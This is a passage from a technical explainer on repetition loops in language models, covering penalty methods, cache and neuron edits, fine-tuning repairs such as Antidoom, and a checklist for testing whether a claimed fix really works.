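5. Give all versions to a fresh, unaltered copy of the model, as in the replay test, and have judges rate only the new reply.

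The table shows invented results, as the share of new replies that are out of character, for cases in which a single explanation is true:

| Version | Model's own replies | User's latest message | Fading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Neutral earlier replies | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| Neutral latest message | 75% | 10% | 80% |
| System prompt repeated | 80% | 80% | 15% |

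Real results will probably be mixed. With 200 conversations per version, the standard error of the difference between rates of 80% and 60% is about 4.5 points, so the experiment could detect a moderate contribution from each source.

Replacing the model's original replies with neutral ones can make the conversation incoherent. A user who writes "what you said about eternity moved me" is answering a reply that is no longer there, and the model may react to the mismatch. The user's message also tells the model what it supposedly said. A useful control replaces the original replies with out-of-character replies from a different conversation, which fit just as badly but keep the persona. If the model then gives many more out-of-character replies than it does after neutral ones, the persona of the earlier text matters, not just its coherence.

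This experiment holds the user's messages fixed to exclude the loop through the user, so it measures only the direct effect of the model's earlier replies on its later ones. To test the loop through the user, the analyst can show people, or a model that plays the user, either the original or the neutral reply at the same point in a conversation and compare the messages they send next. If the original reply leads to clearly more emotional or mystical messages, and such messages shift the model's next reply, the loop through the user is real even if the model's earlier replies have almost no direct effect.

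## Breaking a loop and checking the repair

A text-carried loop depends on every link, so breaking any of them should stop it. A program can change how it picks tokens, what later passes can read from the cache, or the activations. A developer can also edit the model's weights or train it further. Nearly all published repairs concern repetition, where success is easiest to count.

### Changing the choice of token

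Changing how tokens are chosen is a sensible first step because it needs no access to the model's internals and is easy to undo. Raising the temperature makes a loop easier to leave, but Pipis and colleagues point out that it doesn't correct the learning errors behind many reasoning loops. The other common remedy is a repetition penalty, which usually divides the positive logits of all tokens already in the text by a setting θ and multiplies the negative ones by θ.

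*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) shows that the same θ has different effects on different models, so a value that works on one model is a poor guide to another. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the probabilities, so a model's logits can lie anywhere relative to zero, but the penalty's effect depends on where they lie. Suppose a used token has a logit of 2 and an unused one has a logit of 1. With θ = 1.3, the used token drops to 1.54 and stays ahead. If both logits are 10 higher, the model's probabilities are the same, but the used token drops from 12 to 9.23, well below the other token's 11. In Hollows's tests on five models, moving all logits up by 5 instead of down by 5 changed 58% to 96% of the tokens chosen under greedy decoding.

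The penalty also suppresses repetition that the text needs. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) points out that code has to reuse symbols such as "=" and "(". JSON, a format for structured data, has to reuse quotation marks and brackets. If such a symbol has a logit of 20, θ = 1.3 lowers it by 4.6, so an unused token that was 100 times less likely becomes equally likely. Hollows found that the share of valid JSON from a 7-billion-parameter coding model fell from 97% to 23% at θ = 1.3, but only to 95.5% at θ = 1.1.

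*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, by Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reports similar harm in Google's Gemma 4 E4B. They asked the model for the same long Rust program 30 times. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 of the 30 answers reached the length limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented or invalid code. In one, the model wrote "writable!" instead of Rust's "writeln!", probably because the penalty had made the correct name less likely. At 1.15 the code was fine, and the 31-billion-parameter model wrote clean code even at 1.30.

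A penalty of fixed size may also be too weak once a loop has reinforced itself. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, a loop becomes impossible to leave when the repeated token's probability reaches 0.9. Chen and Wang calculate that subtracting 3 from the token's logit raises this threshold only to 0.9945, and in many loops the probability is higher than that. A penalty that grows as the loop continues will eventually make it possible to leave, unless the penalty is capped too low.

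DRY, a method that Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, evaluate, comes close to this. It penalises a token only if the token would continue a passage that is already in the text. At the usual settings, the penalty is

0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2)

where n is the number of matching tokens so far. It is 1.4 logits after three matching tokens and 70 after ten. DRY reduced the share of steps that extended a repeated passage by 47%, while a control that altered the logits equally often without looking for matches had no clear effect.

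To protect formatting, DRY starts counting again at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so a loop of short lines never builds up a long match. All 199 loops that Chen and Wang found with DRY switched on had at most seven tokens between such marks. They propose a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred. The table shows their results for Qwen3 4B on requests for structured output, a set of mathematics problems (MATH-500), and requests to repeat a text exactly:

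| Penalty | Loops that reach the length limit (of 360) | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Successful copying (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 83.0% | 126 |
| DRY | 31 | 68.8% | 29 |
| DRY and count | 0 | 69.4% | 18 |
| Count only | 0 | 83.2% | 76 |

The DRY penalty lowers accuracy in mathematics because derivations reuse expressions. In one solution, the model derived (a+5)(b+2) and then gave (a+5)(a+2) as its answer. Weidmann and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on Llama 3 70B, but they used a larger model and easier problems. On those problems, Qwen3 4B lost only 2.5 points. The count penalty is better for reasoning. A program should switch off either penalty when the user asks for exact copies.

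### Changing the cache or the activations

LoopGuard, a method from Xu, Wu and colleagues, edits the model's cached activations rather than changing how it chooses tokens. It monitors recent output for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of tokens that the model predicted with near certainty. If these signs persist, it deletes the cached activations of the repeated passage and keeps those of the opening instructions, a small sample of the middle, and some of the recent text. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

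This method broke nearly all the loops in the tests, but an output counted as a loop only if it reached at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed. An answer that stopped early with half its content missing would therefore have counted as repaired. The method also throws away context, so it seems better suited to long summaries than to a proof in which every step builds on the last.

Steering is easy to undo as well, but the program must be able to change activations on every pass. Steering is most attractive when the harmful state is easy to recognise, as with activation capping. Repetition features are harder to target because the model also uses them for repetition that the user wants. For this reason, *Qwen-Scope* does not suppress these features during training. A program could wait until it detects a loop before suppressing them, an option that Lazaridis and colleagues leave for future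 work.

### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

Editing a model's weights adds no computation during generation, but it affects every answer. Lazaridis and colleagues edited four Gemma 4 models that looped when asked for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of the television series *The Wire*. Some answers ended in tight loops, which repeat one exact phrase. Others ended in soft loops. For example, the smallest model, E2B, gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88.

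They counted loops with a program that looked for two patterns. It flagged a tight loop if a stretch of 5 to 40 tokens occurred at least three times in a row at the end of the answer, and a soft loop if four consecutive lines were the same apart from their numbering. People then judged 81 outputs without seeing the program's results. They judged 88% of the outputs it had flagged to be repetitive (its precision), and it had flagged 82% of the outputs they found repetitive (its recall). The program missed long repeated blocks and repeats whose wording varied, so an edit that only lengthened the repeated blocks or varied their wording could look like a repair.

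To find candidates for editing, they recorded a looping answer from each model. They switched off the attention or feed-forward part of one layer at a time and measured how the probability of the next loop token changed. Within promising layers, they scored each neuron by

score = −Σ a(p) · ∂log P/∂a(p), with the sum running over all positions p

where a(p) is the neuron's activity at position p and P is the probability of the loop token. The score estimates how much log P would change if the neuron's output were zero, so neurons that support the loop have negative scores. They then tried edits to the top-ranked neurons on complete answers to eight prompts, with eight random seeds each and the model's reasoning mode on and off. In the 26B model, where the feed-forward network consists largely of experts that each process only some tokens, they disabled whole experts instead.

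After choosing the edits, they tested them on six new prompts with eight new seeds:

| Model | Edit | Loops when choosing the edit (of 128) | Loops on new prompts and seeds (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

Loops on the new prompts fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. Allowing for differences between prompts, the average reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. Four of the six prompts were paraphrases of earlier ones, and all the loops occurred on these four. The edits therefore work on lists of this kind, but it is unclear how far the effect extends to other tasks.

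Lazaridis and colleagues also compared each edit with five random ones that changed the same number of units in the same layers and in the same way. The chosen edit left fewer loops than any of the five in E4B, in E2B with reasoning off, and in 31B with reasoning on. 31B with reasoning off had no loops to remove. In 26B and in E2B with reasoning on, some random edits did at least as well, so the fall from 9 to 6 in 26B is not evidence that the three chosen experts have a special role in looping.

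In E2B, reversing the sign of a single neuron's output removed all 13 loops on the original prompts. On the new prompts, the same edit removed five loops but created three, so the total fell only from 6 to 4. The number of answers that ended naturally also fell, from 90 to 81 of 96. The two-neuron edit in the table reverses the first neuron's output slightly less strongly and also amplifies a second neuron.

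### Where a loop appears and where an edit works

The one-token test was a poor guide to where E2B needed editing. In the recorded loop, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Switching off the feed-forward part of layer 13 reduced this to 0.017, and switching off the feed-forward part of layer 15 reduced it to 0.002. Switching off the attention part of layer 14 reduced it almost to zero. Yet when Lazaridis and colleagues removed loop-supporting neurons in layer 15, the result was worse than with no edit, because the model settled on a different constellation. The successful edit changed neurons in layers 10 and 12, where the one-token test had found almost no effect.

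Layers 13 to 15 may only write whichever name the model has settled on, while the neuron in layer 10 influences whether it settles on one name at all. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that this neuron has a tiny effect at each token, which adds up over hundreds of tokens.

The neuron's push may be larger than it looks. Switching off the neuron changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001, but when a probability is already 0.99997, even a loss of 1.4 logits lowers it by less than that. The same loss would lower a probability of 0.5 to 0.20. An analyst should therefore measure such effects in logits and include positions from before the loop became nearly certain.

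The rankings also varied from one looping answer to another. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the analysis on six answers from E4B and six from 31B, the layer with the strongest effect was never the one they had edited. Even between answers to the same prompt, the neuron rankings correlated on average at only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B.

Loops about different topics also seem to depend on partly different neurons. The edit to 31B combines the 1,000 top-ranked neurons from a loop about the series *Firefly* with the top 100 from a loop about *The Wire*, 38 of which are also in the *Firefly* group. With reasoning on, this edit removed all 13 loops in 64 answers. Removing only neurons that ranked high for both series left 9 to 11 loops. A ranking from one looping answer can therefore identify candidate neurons, but finding out which ones matter requires testing edits on complete answers.

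Weight edits are worth considering when loops occur on a narrow, known set of prompts and the developer can't afford to retrain the model. They would be hard to justify for a behaviour that is only sometimes unwanted, because the edit stays active even when the behaviour is useful.

### Doom looping and missing facts

The tests in the table above stopped after 1,536 tokens. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the edits still worked in E2B and E4B, but the two larger models often started doom looping, in which a model keeps revising the same uncertain fact without settling it. One 31B answer went on for thousands of tokens about the title of a single episode of *The Wire*. It contained the words "I am looping" and a promise to list the titles correctly, but the looping continued.

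The table shows how 48 answers per row ended on three difficult prompts, with reasoning on:

| Model | Repetition penalty | Repeating at the limit | Still revising at the limit | Natural ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | none | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | none | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, unedited | 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, unedited | none | 26 | 6 | 16 |
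| 31B, edited | none | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, unedited | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 (two after a loop) |

Without a penalty, the edits clearly reduced repetition, but fewer answers ended naturally than before. Most of the answers that had looped now corrected themselves endlessly instead. In the 26B model, a mild penalty alone helped far more answers finish than the edit alone did.

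Removing a loop can't supply a missing fact. If an edit makes a wrong title less likely, the probability moves to whatever else the model might write there. A model that never learned the right title can only produce other wrong titles or more doubts, much as a model prompted for the seahorse emoji can only produce other emojis. It needs to output "I don't know" or look the title up.

Lazaridis and colleagues think missing knowledge is a plausible cause of doom looping, but they didn't test this. A simple test would be to put the correct episode list in the prompt. If the model keeps revising even then, something other than missing knowledge is sustaining the loop.

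The edit to 31B also disrupted useful repetition. Before listing the constellations, the unedited model went through the alphabet as a check, ending with entries such as "W: (none), X: (none)". With a 4,000-token limit, it produced all 88 names in five of eight answers. The edited model usually skipped this check and started doom looping instead, and it completed the list only once.

### Training the model to leave loops

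Training suits developers who see loops on many kinds of prompt and can accept the risk of harming the model's other abilities. Unlikelihood training, an early method from 2019, directly lowers the probability of repeated or otherwise unwanted continuations.

A recent method called Antidoom changes the model only where a loop begins. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as follows (here "doom loop" means verbatim repetition):

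1. Generate answers at low temperature to prompts that tend to cause loops.
2. Find passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters.
3. Go to the first token of the first repeat, and take up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own most likely tokens.
4. Train the model to prefer these alternatives at that position, while holding the rest of its probabilities close to their original values.

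Intervening at the first repeat makes sense because self-reinforcement has barely begun and other continuations are still reasonably likely. Many loops start with ordinary words such as "the", "So" or "Wait", and suppressing these words too strongly harms reasoning, so Liquid AI limits how often each appears in the training pairs.

In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, the loop rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4%, and benchmark scores rose because more answers reached a conclusion. Collecting the training pairs took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU. The first round can expose other tokens that start loops, so Liquid AI sometimes runs a second round.

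Lazaridis and colleagues compared Antidoom with an edit to 100 neurons in Qwen3.5 4B. They tested on 400 prompts that had not been used to develop either repair, and counted loops with Antidoom's own detector.

| Version | Loops | Natural endings | Accuracy on GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 95 | 88% |
| 100 neurons edited | 104 | 166 | 95% |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 189 | 90% |
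| Antidoom, one full pass through the data | 26 | – | 15% |

Antidoom removed every detected loop when training ended early, but 113 of the 181 answers that had looped still ran to the length limit. Training for longer brought some loops back and ruined the model's ability to do mathematics. Antidoom removed four loops in Gemma 4 E4B and created four others, but the procedure yielded only about 2,080 training pairs for that model instead of 20,000.

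With little data, ordinary fine-tuning on good examples may work better than preference training. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 200 clean long examples lowered the repetition rate on a long Chinese task from 20% to 0%, while preference training with 169 or 218 pairs didn't help. It also recommends that the preferred and rejected texts differ only in the fault. If the preferred texts are also shorter, the model may just learn to write less.

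### A checklist for a claimed repair

1. **Whole answers.** Generate complete answers at the lengths people actually use. A lower probability for the next loop token is not enough, and a short limit can hide doom looping.
2. **Unseen prompts and seeds.** Test on prompts and seeds that played no part in choosing the repair, and include different tasks as well as paraphrases. Use enough samples. If 20% of answers loop and the repair does nothing, three samples will still show no loops 51% of the time, ten samples 11% of the time, and 21 samples less than 1% of the time.
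3. **Matched random controls.** Compare the repair with random changes of the same size, in the same place and of the same kind. An edit no better than random will beat five random ones by luck one time in six, so 19 or more controls are preferable.
4. **Natural endings.** Count how many answers finish by themselves. An answer that no longer loops but still runs to the limit is not a success.
5. **Correct content.** Check the answers against a key, and count missing items as well as wrong ones. E2B's edit removed most of its loops, but with reasoning on, its answers had 13 fewer distinct list items on average.
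6. **Legitimate repetition.** Ask for a song with a refrain, a long JSON file, a program and several exact copies of a sentence. Compare the results with those of the unrepaired model.
7. **No new loop in its place.** Run the same prompts and seeds before and after the repair, and count removed and newly created loops separately. Read some of the answers that the detector passed, looking for long repeated blocks and for the same idea in new words.
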